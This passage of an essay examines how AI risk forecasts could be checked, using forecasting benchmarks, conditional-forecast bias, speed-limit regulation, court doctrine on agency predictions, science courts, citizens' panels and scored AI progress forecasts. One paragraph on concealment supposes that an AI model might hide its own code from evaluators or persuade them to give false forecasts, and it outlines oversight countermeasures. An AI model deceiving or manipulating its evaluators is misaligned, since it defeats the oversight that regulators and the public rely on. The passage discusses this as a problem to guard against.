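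Some of the models' apparent skill may also come from copying human forecasters, because entrants can see the market price on ForecastBench's market questions. *The copier line* compares 527 entries with the score someone would get by simply repeating that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better once the analysis accounted for the number of comparisons, although the median superforecaster and one entry called Cassi passed a less strict test. This matters for Abaluck's plan because no liquid market exists on whether GPT-7 will help kill a million people, so his evaluators would have no price to copy.

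The comparison is also unfair to the models because it sets a single model against the median of many superforecasters, as a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members. A regulator could use a crowd of models too, and Abaluck proposes several evaluators.

These tables mostly cover the wrong sort of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions with known answers are mainly short-term ones from databases. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to criticise the test, but anyone can verify this criticism. In its review, Metaculus also found no study of how well AI systems forecast from an organisation's private documents. Abaluck expects inside information to give his evaluators an advantage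 over the best humans. That may be true, but it is still a guess, and a company could test it cheaply by having a few models forecast its own release dates.

### When a conditional forecast misleads

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Abaluck's evaluators would forecast harm if a company releases a model. That forecast can differ a lot from the harm that releasing the model would cause, because companies choose which models to release.

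Suppose a company builds 1,000 models. Half are safe, each with a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm if released, and half are unsafe, each with a 20 percent chance. The company tests them and releases 90 percent of the safe ones but only 10 percent of the unsafe ones.

| Group | Safe models | Unsafe models | Harmful cases expected if released | Chance of harm per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
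| Models the company releases | 450 | 50 | 14.5 | 2.9% |
| Models it holds back | 50 | 450 | 90.5 | 18.1% |
| All models | 500 | 500 | 105 | 10.5% |

A forecaster who knows these habits but can't see the test results should put the chance of harm, given release, at 2.9 percent, and she would be perfectly calibrated. But that figure depends on the company's caution. If a regulator took it as the danger of releasing any model and told the company it could stop testing, the chance of harm would rise to 10.5 percent. A prediction market has the same problem if it refunds traders when the company doesn't release the model, because they then only need to consider the models it would choose to release.

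Access to the company reduces the error. An evaluator that knew everything the company knew about a particular model would forecast 1 percent or 20 percent for it, and the company's decision to release it would add no information. This is a better argument for inside access than the one about accuracy, but it fails if the company knows something the evaluator doesn't. It also fails if the evaluator forecasts before the tests, because a later decision to release the model would then suggest that the results were good.

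Forecasts about laws go wrong in the opposite direction. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of a national mask mandate. Governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without, even if she is sure that masks save lives. Similarly, legislators are more likely to pass a strict AI law after a frightening incident. The forecast probability of catastrophe could therefore be higher with a strict law than without one, and an opponent could cite the figures as proof that the law was dangerous.

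As a remedy, *Reciprocal Scoring* proposes asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. That is the right question for a legislator, but only reciprocal scoring or argument can support the answer.

Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, describes policy as predicting the future and how an intervention will change it. For a competition on AI policy, it supplied forecasts for five scenarios and had participants write advice for political leaders. Judges graded the advice, including participants' claims about what their policies would achieve, but no one scored those claims against what happened.

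Abaluck agrees that regulators would ideally want forecasts of what each possible measure would change, but he thinks these depend too much on the measure's details. He thinks regulators can at least learn from a conditional forecast that something needs doing. In the example above they might not learn even that, because 2.9 percent could fall below the trigger while the danger of relaxing the tests was far above it.

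### Concealment and the missing trigger

Companies would have strong reasons to hide information from the evaluators, because an alarming research note could stop their work. Abaluck proposes audits to check that the records are complete, and penalties that range from fines to criminal charges and the loss of permission to train or release frontier models. These measures might deter a company from deleting files, but they would do less to make engineers write down what legal advice already encourages them to keep out of their emails.

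An AI model might also conceal its own code from the evaluators, or persuade them to give a false forecast. Abaluck would use evaluators of different origins, keep their identity secret from the companies, and sound an alarm if anyone detected communication with them. He also thinks a sophisticated evaluator should allow for concealment in its forecast. He doesn't believe anyone can rule it out entirely, and leaves how to prevent it to alignment researchers.

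The companies would also have a fair complaint, since an evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude would be reading OpenAI's code. Abaluck proposes running the evaluators in secure systems with no outgoing connection, releasing only the probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators. This protects trade secrets but makes the forecasts hard to justify to the public, who could see that a probability had risen from 0.5 to 2 percent but not why.

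Thin markets matter less in this scheme because a model will give a probability even for an event nobody trades on. Abaluck would still feed market prices into the evaluators, and suggests that companies give employees money they must use to trade on internal markets. Employees might well reveal things through their trades that they wouldn't put in a report. But according to Metaculus's review, earlier company markets failed because they were costly, disruptive and time-consuming, and because good questions were hard to write. If market prices helped decide whether a company had to pause, employees' trades could also affect their own jobs.

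Abaluck doesn't say how high the probability must be to trigger a pause. He thinks a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year would clearly demand immediate action, which few people would dispute, and leaves the rest for separate analysis. Regulators could use the action threshold C/(rL) to get a figure, but only if they knew what a pause would cost and how much of the risk it would remove, and the evaluators don't provide either estimate.

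He also suggests that, if the dashboard covers several dangers, its headline number might be the highest of their probabilities. That could badly understate the total risk. With ten independent dangers of 4 percent each, the headline would be 4 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 34 percent (1 − 0.96^10).

Another problem, which Abaluck doesn't discuss, is that nobody can score a forecast that blocks a release. If the trigger works, the company doesn't release the model, so the condition in the forecast never comes true. Regulators would learn how accurate the evaluators were when they allowed a release, but not when they raised an alarm, so they couldn't tell from an evaluator's record whether it consistently exaggerated serious dangers. The more frequent test questions would help a little. Apart from those, the people harmed by a false alarm could only dispute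 the reasoning, which would be under seal.

### Speed limits as an alternative

Abaluck says he aims to set a suitable speed limit for AI, an idea he takes from the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026). In *Technology Speed Limits*, they ask how a regulator should control a company that may know more than the regulator does. In their model, nobody knows at first whether a technology is good or bad. People can learn by using more of it, which they can't undo, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

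An adaptive speed limit provably gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then forbids the company from going faster, and revises the limit as evidence comes in. For example, it might let the largest training run double this year, and allow more next year if the results are reassuring.

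The limit works because the company remains free to go slower. If a company that likes risk chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something that made it cautious. Society, which likes risk less, would want it to hold back too. So the regulator benefits from the company's private knowledge without seeing it. Abaluck's regulator, by contrast, has to get that knowledge from the company's files, which gives the company a reason to hide it.

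Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under certain assumptions, among rules with such a guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace with a better one. That is an advantage over a threat that a government may later not want to carry out. But the model has only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a firm speeds up for fear of a rival. It also assumes that the company can't tamper with what the regulator learns.

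A speed limit still requires forecasts, because the regulator has to start from some estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. If that estimate is far too low, the limit will be too high, and a company that shares the mistake will move as fast as the limit allows. Abaluck's evaluators could improve the estimate, while the limit would make the outcome depend less on finding every concealed document. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limits should lie, who should set them and how to enforce them.

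## Courts, legislatures and citizens as checkers

Being good at forecasting does not give anyone a special right to decide how much risk other people should accept. Some philosophers and political theorists argue that forecasts themselves involve such decisions, like the choices Douglas found in the dioxin studies. On this view, experts should inform a decision, but whoever tests a disputed forecast should either answer to the public or hear both sides argue.

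People who hold this view dislike the slogan "follow the science", which British ministers often used early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Badano's *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* gives a stylised example of the value judgements it can hide. Suppose SAGE, the group of scientists advising the British government, had to say whether a lockdown was still necessary to stop infections from growing. If they gave great weight to industry's interests, they would want very strong evidence before saying yes, so they might say no. Ministers would then lift the lockdown believing they had only followed the evidence, even though nobody had voted on how much weight industry deserved.

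The criticism is fair, but an author's value judgements don't make a forecast false. Politicians who dislike a well-supported forecast could misuse the criticism to dismiss the forecast as politics.

### What advisers owe the public

Rawls expected judges, legislators and ministers to justify their decisions by public reasons, but he left scientists free to reason as they liked. That exemption made sense if scientific advisers only supplied facts. Badano argues that they also supply values, so they should follow public reason too. Otherwise an adviser's private convictions could determine what the state makes people do.

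He puts three conditions on the values that advisers use. One is that the values must not depend on a religion or a whole philosophy of life. An adviser reviewing genetically modified crops may not count perverting the natural order as a harm, but she may consider whether a few companies will gain control of farming. Likewise, an adviser on AI shouldn't be quicker to call a model dangerous because she thinks building a thinking machine is hubris, or slower because she thinks humanity is destined to build its successors.

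Advisers must also treat everyone as free and equal. Badano mentions the suspicion that medical researchers were slow to study AIDS because the people dying were gay, which would violate this condition.

Finally, advisers must put basic rights and opportunities ahead of the general good. Badano illustrates this with data on university staff in science and engineering, where 41 percent of the women and 47.2 percent of the men stayed in their posts. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, is below 0.05. One suitable test gives 0.047 and another gives exactly 0.05, so whether the universities appear to have a problem depends on which test the advisers use. Badano thinks they should use the one less likely to miss real discrimination, because equal opportunity matters more than the money a needless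 programme would waste.

Badano would similarly have advisers on dioxin give some priority to public health over costs to industry. This suggests that advisers on AI should lean towards reporting a danger. The approach is less helpful for open releases, because a researcher's freedom to publish is also a liberty, and Badano's ranking doesn't settle how to weigh one person's liberty against another's safety.

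Researchers who don't advise governments may use whatever values they like, but they should disclose their data, conflicts of interest and main value judgements. An adviser can then work out what a study would have concluded with more acceptable values. She can't do this for an AI evaluation if the company gives her only the conclusion.

Badano thinks an adviser who works for one government should use that government's conception of justice, provided it is reasonable. Members of a committee that writes public reports, such as the UN panel, may use their own. He accepts that these members will often disagree and may have to vote. So although his conditions rule out some bad reasons for a forecast, a legislator could still receive several very different forecasts that all meet them.

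### Hedged findings

An adviser can sometimes avoid a contested value judgement by claiming less. The philosopher Gregor Betz argued that scientists could keep values out of their findings by qualifying each one until it was practically certain. Ward and Creel, in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, reply that few useful findings are that certain. A climate scientist might have to report that temperatures will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, a range too wide to help anyone plan a sea wall.

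Ward and Creel defend hedging for a different reason. A hedged claim often rests on standards that everyone shares, even when the unhedged version does not. Suppose a new drug helps rats with a form of Parkinson's disease. Scientists disagree about how much results in rats show about people, so they can't all accept that the drug slows Parkinson's. But they can all accept that it slows the disease in rats by four to six weeks, or that it slows Parkinson's if people respond as rats do. Under the accessibility test, which Ward and Creel take from Badano and Bonotti, a state can use these weaker claims to justify a rule.

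An AI evaluator could hedge in the same way by reporting how many more steps of a harmless laboratory task novices completed with a model than with a search engine, rather than reporting that the model enables them to make a biological weapon. She could add that the model would be dangerous if the task resembled weapons work. A biologist who rejected that assumption could still accept the result.

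This works only if people share standards for judging the weaker claim. Drug researchers agree on how to run a randomised trial, but AI evaluators don't yet agree on how to test a model. Ward and Creel admit that some hedges would make a finding too complicated for most people to follow, but offer no rule for those cases.

One objection to scientists hedging their findings is that it leaves the hard decision to officials, who must still choose whether to ban the model. One reply is that officials have fair ways to decide, such as postponing the question or taking a vote, and that scientists shouldn't quietly decide for them. That is a good answer for a legislature, but it's less helpful to an agency that must act on a release due next week. The agency will have to make the judgement itself and perhaps defend it in court.

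### How judges review official predictions

In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court reviewed a workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the amount allowed in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had very little evidence of harm at 10. In the only study to suggest an increased risk of leukaemia at around that level, three of 594 workers had died of the disease, compared with an expected 0.2, but all three had probably worked with other carcinogens. OSHA relied instead on a general policy of assuming that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and setting the limit as low as companies could manage.

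The justices struck down the limit. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had wanted workplaces to be safe, but not necessarily free of all risk. Before setting a new limit, OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk that the limit would reduce. Stevens thought that a one in a billion chance of death clearly wasn't significant, while a reasonable person might well think that one in a thousand was. OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability, and it could err towards protecting people too much if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. But it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, a requirement that only three of the nine justices, including Stevens, supported.

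An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate, though it might have helped the agency's case. Over a 45-year career, it implies a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 for each worker (2 × 45 ÷ (6 × 30,000)), much closer to Stevens's one in a thousand than to his one in a billion. In 1987 OSHA adopted the same limit again, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

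Three years after the Benzene case, the US Supreme Court reviewed a Nuclear Regulatory Commission forecast in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in underground salt, would never leak. It admitted that water might get in, for instance after a meteor strike, and that it had only "tentative but favorable" evidence that it could find a suitable site.

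The justices unanimously upheld the assumption. The commission had used it for a limited purpose and had deliberately overstated other releases of radioactive material in the same table. They added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". The commission still had to consider and disclose the uncertainties, which it had done. More than 40 years later, the United States has no permanent repository for the waste from its power stations, so nobody has been able to check this forecast against the outcome.

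Differences between the statutes help reconcile the two rulings. In the Benzene case, the lead opinion held that the statute required a finding of significant risk and that OSHA hadn't made one. The statute in Baltimore Gas required the commission only to consider environmental effects and tell the public about them. Legislators can therefore decide how much an agency must show. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes made a rule's opponents prove that a substance was safe. Congress could likewise make AI developers who oppose a rule prove that their systems are safe.

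In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court left in place deferential review of agencies' "policymaking and factfinding", which should cover most forecasts. If Congress told an agency to prevent "catastrophic" AI risks, a judge would decide what the word meant, then largely defer to the agency on whether a particular model posed such a risk.

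In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the European Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The Council of the European Union had imposed the ban because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, and Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, had challenged it. *Precautionary Principle*, a legal commentary, quotes the court as holding that officials don't need conclusive evidence of a risk but may not take a "purely hypothetical approach" based on conjecture. They must first assess how probable the harm is and how serious it would be.

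The Council had also departed from the opinion of an official scientific committee. The judges accepted this, on the grounds that scientific authority isn't enough to justify the use of public power and that a committee of scientists has no democratic mandate. But officials who reject scientific advice must give reasons supported by evidence of comparable quality. This is close to the view that accountable people should make decisions with information from experts.

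The precautionary principle can also count against officials who permit something. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* treats it as a limit on their discretion. In 2007 the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat.

### Testing a limit on release

Suppose officials ban anyone from publishing one AI model's weights for a year. At first they have only expert estimates of the chance that an open release would lead to a catastrophe. These range from 0.01 to 10 percent and follow no agreed method. Later they also have a trial in which novices using the model did much better at a harmless version of weapons work than novices using a search engine. The table gives the likely results if the same kind of legal duty applied to AI.

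| Test | Expert estimates only | Estimates and the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene: find a significant risk that the rule would reduce | Probably fails | Could pass, if people can't easily get an equally capable model elsewhere |
| Baltimore Gas: consider the uncertainties and disclose them | Could pass | Probably passes |
| Pfizer: assess how probable and how serious the harm is, without relying on conjecture | Probably fails | Probably passes |

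Officials couldn't satisfy the Benzene test by arguing that every capable model carries some risk and that the developer hasn't proved this one safe, because OSHA used the same reasoning about carcinogens in that case and lost.

Stevens's burden of proof could also block a rule that an ordinary calculation would support. Suppose a judge treats any chance of catastrophe above 1 percent as significant. One group of experts puts the risk at 10 percent, and another puts it at 0.01 percent. Officials think there is a 40 percent chance that the first group is right and a 60 percent chance that the second is. The risk is then more likely than not insignificant, so the rule fails. Yet the weighted average of the estimates is about 4 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.01), four times the 1 percent action threshold in the earlier example.

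Baltimore Gas has the opposite weakness, because under it judges defer most to the forecasts that are hardest to check. This is nearly the reverse of what Narayanan and Kapoor want. An agency that predicted no open model would cause serious harm could expect the same deference as one that predicted disaster. The duty to disclose uncertainties is more useful, because researchers and voters can examine them even if the judge doesn't.

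A rule that only gathers information should be easier to defend. Stevens suggested that OSHA could monitor workers exposed to less than the legal limit, to check the assumptions behind it. According to the US Department of Justice, medical experts recommended surveillance of workers in cottonseed oil mills partly to gather evidence for assessing the risk accurately, although the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk to lower the exposure limits. An AI agency with only the expert estimates could likewise require tests before a release and use the results to decide whether it needed a ban.

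American judges might also defer less if a ban restricted speech. They have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, and a developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, argues that judges shouldn't defer as usual to an agency's science when the agency restricts a constitutional right. If judges accepted both arguments, officials would have to defend their forecast in much more detail.

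### Legislatures and the science court

Judges demand much less evidence from legislatures than from agencies. American courts usually uphold a law that doesn't restrict a fundamental right if rational speculation supports it, so a judge is unlikely to examine whether California's forecasts of catastrophic risk were sound. Legislators have to check those forecasts themselves, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. That gives legislators a reason to care about harms that appear before the next election, but little reason to be accurate about a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening in ten years.

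Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that it would have its own specialists to help with technical questions. A board divided equally between the parties oversaw the office until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Such an office can explain why experts disagree, but it doesn't require them to respond to each other.

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court, which was meant to separate scientific questions from political ones, and advocates from judges. In the version that a federal task force developed in the 1970s, each side has a case manager who lists the factual claims it relies on. The other side accepts or disputes each claim, and advocates cross-examine each other about the disputed ones. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the result. They publish findings of fact but don't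 recommend a policy. The federal government never held the experiment that the task force recommended.

The procedure would suit some AI disputes. With the imagined model, both sides might accept the trial's results at once, then argue about whether the harmless task resembles weapons work. A legislature would at least learn which assumption the forecast depended on. An advocate would also have to defend a probability under questioning from someone looking for its weakest point, whereas a reader of an expert report can't ask such questions.

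But Kantrowitz's judges would still have to decide how much evidence was enough, which is the kind of value judgement he hoped to exclude. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revives the science court with a jury of ordinary citizens as the judges, while experts still argue the opposing sides. According to Ward and Creel, she worries that scientists whose value judgements shape policy have more political influence than other citizens. She also thinks that advice usually becomes less useful as it becomes more neutral, so she has little hope of removing the values altogether.

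Badano notes that Pamuk also discusses having expert committees publish minority opinions. For AI forecasts, these opinions might be as valuable as a verdict. If a jury accepted that a model was dangerous and an expert who disagreed turned out to be right, her published reasons would help the next jury.

An adversarial hearing can give a misleading impression of the evidence. If 95 experts think a risk is negligible and five don't, giving each side an hour makes the question look more open than it is. Advocates also leave out anything that would help their opponents, although a good forecaster should volunteer it. A legislature could reduce both problems by having each side declare at the start how many specialists share its view and which evidence counts against it.

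### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel or assembly is usually less adversarial. Organisers choose people by lottery, have experts brief them, and ask them to agree on recommendations. According to Badano, Douglas has supported such exercises because she thinks a small elite shouldn't impose its values on everyone else through science.

Badano doubts that shared values give a forecast legitimacy. Some citizens are prejudiced, and supporters of panels generally agree that organisers should ignore racist or misogynistic views. But he argues that any legitimacy then comes mainly from the principle used to filter the views. Even after filtering, people rarely agree, so the panel ends up with the values held by most of a subset of citizens, which isn't so different from using the scientists' values. This is a strong objection to the claim that a panel speaks for everyone. A panel could still be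 worth having because its members ask questions that specialists have stopped asking.

Governments and campaigners have already held panels on AI. In 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit, the British campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 people chosen by lottery. In 2024 the Belgian government gathered 60 randomly selected residents to advise on European AI policy. Both groups mainly considered how society should use and govern AI. Their recommendations are evidence that ordinary people can discuss the subject sensibly, but not that they can judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 or 10 percent.

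A panel might do better with the value judgement inside the forecast. Organisers could ask its members how many needless one-year delays they would accept to prevent one catastrophic release. If they answer 99, they regard a missed catastrophe as 99 times as bad as a needless delay. They should then want a delay whenever the chance p of catastrophe satisfies 99p > 1 − p, or p > 1 percent, assuming the delay would prevent the catastrophe. Forecasters could estimate p separately. Evaluators would still make earlier choices about how to test the model, but they would know from the panel's answer which error the public minds more.

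### Competence, delay and money

Judges and jurors know far less about AI than the people they would be checking. Ward and Creel see hedging as a complement to public involvement, but they warn that many scientific questions are too complex for non-experts and that participants are often unrepresentative.

Adding jurors makes a majority verdict more reliable only if each juror is more likely than not to be right. Suppose 15 jurors answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 79 percent of the time. If each has a 45 percent chance, perhaps because the less accurate expert is more charming, the majority will be right only about 35 percent of the time. Jurors who hear the same witnesses also aren't independent, so one persuasive error could mislead most of them. They are probably best at noticing whether an expert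 has answered an objection or evaded it, and a jury could report that without estimating a probability.

Courts are also slow. The nuclear commission adopted its first rule on waste in 1974, and the litigation lasted until 1983. OSHA first tried to impose its lower benzene limit in 1977 and took ten years to adopt one that lasted. An AI model could be replaced several times in that period. The delay does most harm if a court suspends a rule in the meantime, as one did with OSHA's emergency limit on benzene two days before it was due to take effect. California's November recommendations would instead make companies obey a shutdown order while they challenged it. This protects the public, but the company bears the losses from a mistaken forecast until the judges rule. Science courts and citizens' panels would have to start early, on questions likely to matter for several generations of models,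 such as whether a type of laboratory test predicts real danger.

Money may be harder to deal with. A large AI company can hire a dozen experts and appeal for years, but a small developer that depends on open models can't, and neither can a group of parents who think a model is dangerous. Panels are costly too, because someone must pay for recruitment, briefing and the participants' time. A public fund could pay for advocates on both sides of a science court, but it couldn't give them equal information. The company's experts would have worked with the model for months, while opposing experts would know only what the company had published or a judge had forced it to hand over.

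## Which AI forecasts have been checked, and how they did

For several years, forecasters have made predictions about AI that specify a date, and the dates for a few dozen have now passed. Most of these predictions are about test scores, revenue and other things measurable within a year or two. Far fewer are about harm, and hardly any are about the effects of a law.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group of superforecasters or specialists, and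 then argued and revised their answers in mixed groups. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

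| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the specialists' gives about 1 in 500. These products exaggerate the mistake because the outcomes aren't independent. A model that is unexpectedly good at competition problems will probably be unexpectedly good at exams too.

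Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the institute, describes two explanations for the run of underestimates since 2022. Some experts think the underestimates are one large correlated error, which need not continue. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method, starting from how often something happened in the past and adjusting a little, fails for AI. The people who did better on AI may instead have trusted the big idea that more computation reliably produces more capable models. Four test results are too few to show which explanation is right.

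The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

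Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend. A legislature checking a capability forecast should therefore first ask how far it departs from the trend, and why.

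The institute had also hoped to learn whether accurate short-run forecasters share a view of long-run risks, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of catastrophe by 2100. With so few questions, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who trusts extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually beat specialists. The tournament gives little support to this advice, as the superforecasters had no overall advantage and did worse on AI.

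### Errors in both directions

Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI progress depends a great deal on who is forecasting, though some people conclude that everyone underestimates it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised, in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and did so again in a follow-up. AI experts were even further off.

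Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who were surveyed about what would happen by the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter and social media. They were unusually worried about AI and expected it to advance quickly. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

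| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 is the human baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
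| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast test scores well, except on Cybench. The starting values for SWE-bench and FrontierMath were soon out of date, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the top scores to 72 and 24 percent. The respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory, expecting about half the revenue that the companies earned and about three times the actual level of public concern. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the survey gives little help in choosing between long-run views.

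A more ambitious forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's first year with events. It found that, on the numerical predictions, overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario.

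That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace with the forecast. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The group preferred to average over categories, because computing power isn't its main source of uncertainty. That choice is reasonable, and it makes the group's own forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust the group.

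It was also unclear which prediction to grade, because a graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that models can complete had grown at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a central version of the underlying model. If a regulator had relied on the graph, the line it showed would have to count as the forecast.

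The software test caused a similar dispute. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project found a best score of 74.5 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, an increase of only about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the same prediction "remarkably close", citing 80 percent for Opus 4.1 and 82 percent for a newer model in September. Companies often publish a second, higher score for the same model using extra computation during the test, which probably explains the difference. People who write forecasting questions therefore have to specify which score counts.

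The test was also defective. OpenAI examined 138 of the test's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59 percent of those, or about 16 percent of the whole test, had checks that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A forecast of 85 percent may therefore have been wrong partly because of these defects, and not only because the forecaster misjudged AI.

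Other parts of *AI 2027* were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The group also judged most of its descriptions of events to be on pace, though such descriptions are hard to grade. One reader complained that the scenario said companies would update their models "frequently" without saying how often. The group overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, expecting three to nine months and finding two at most.

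The group calculated that, at 65 percent of the original pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both estimates assume that a scenario roughly right about coding tools and revenue is also right about machines designing better machines, which none of the 2025 predictions tested.

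*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work, by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, the scorecard rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as wrong. A legislator who believed that prediction would have seen little reason to worry about open releases.

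LEAP, the standing panel of experts and superforecasters, began only in 2025, so most of its questions remain open. Two can already be judged. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That was years earlier than the median expert had forecast, but a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The gap between 14 and 33 percent is about three problems.

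In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that any model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The longest METR had measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours, before the survey closed. The medians would be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

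### Which trend to extend

A forecaster who extends a trend still has to decide where the trend starts. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different doubling times for this measure over different periods.

If the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, that horizon has to double 3.38 times (log₂(167 ÷ 16)) to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The last column assumes the growth starts on 1 April 2026.

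| Data used | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 300 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 440 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | about 670 days | January 2028 |

All three forecasts extend a measured trend from the same table, but they differ by a year. A year's difference matters if a legislature meets once a year or a safeguard takes 18 months to build. The full series includes more models but averages over a period when progress may have sped up. The recent series would show such a change sooner, but a few unusual models can distort it.

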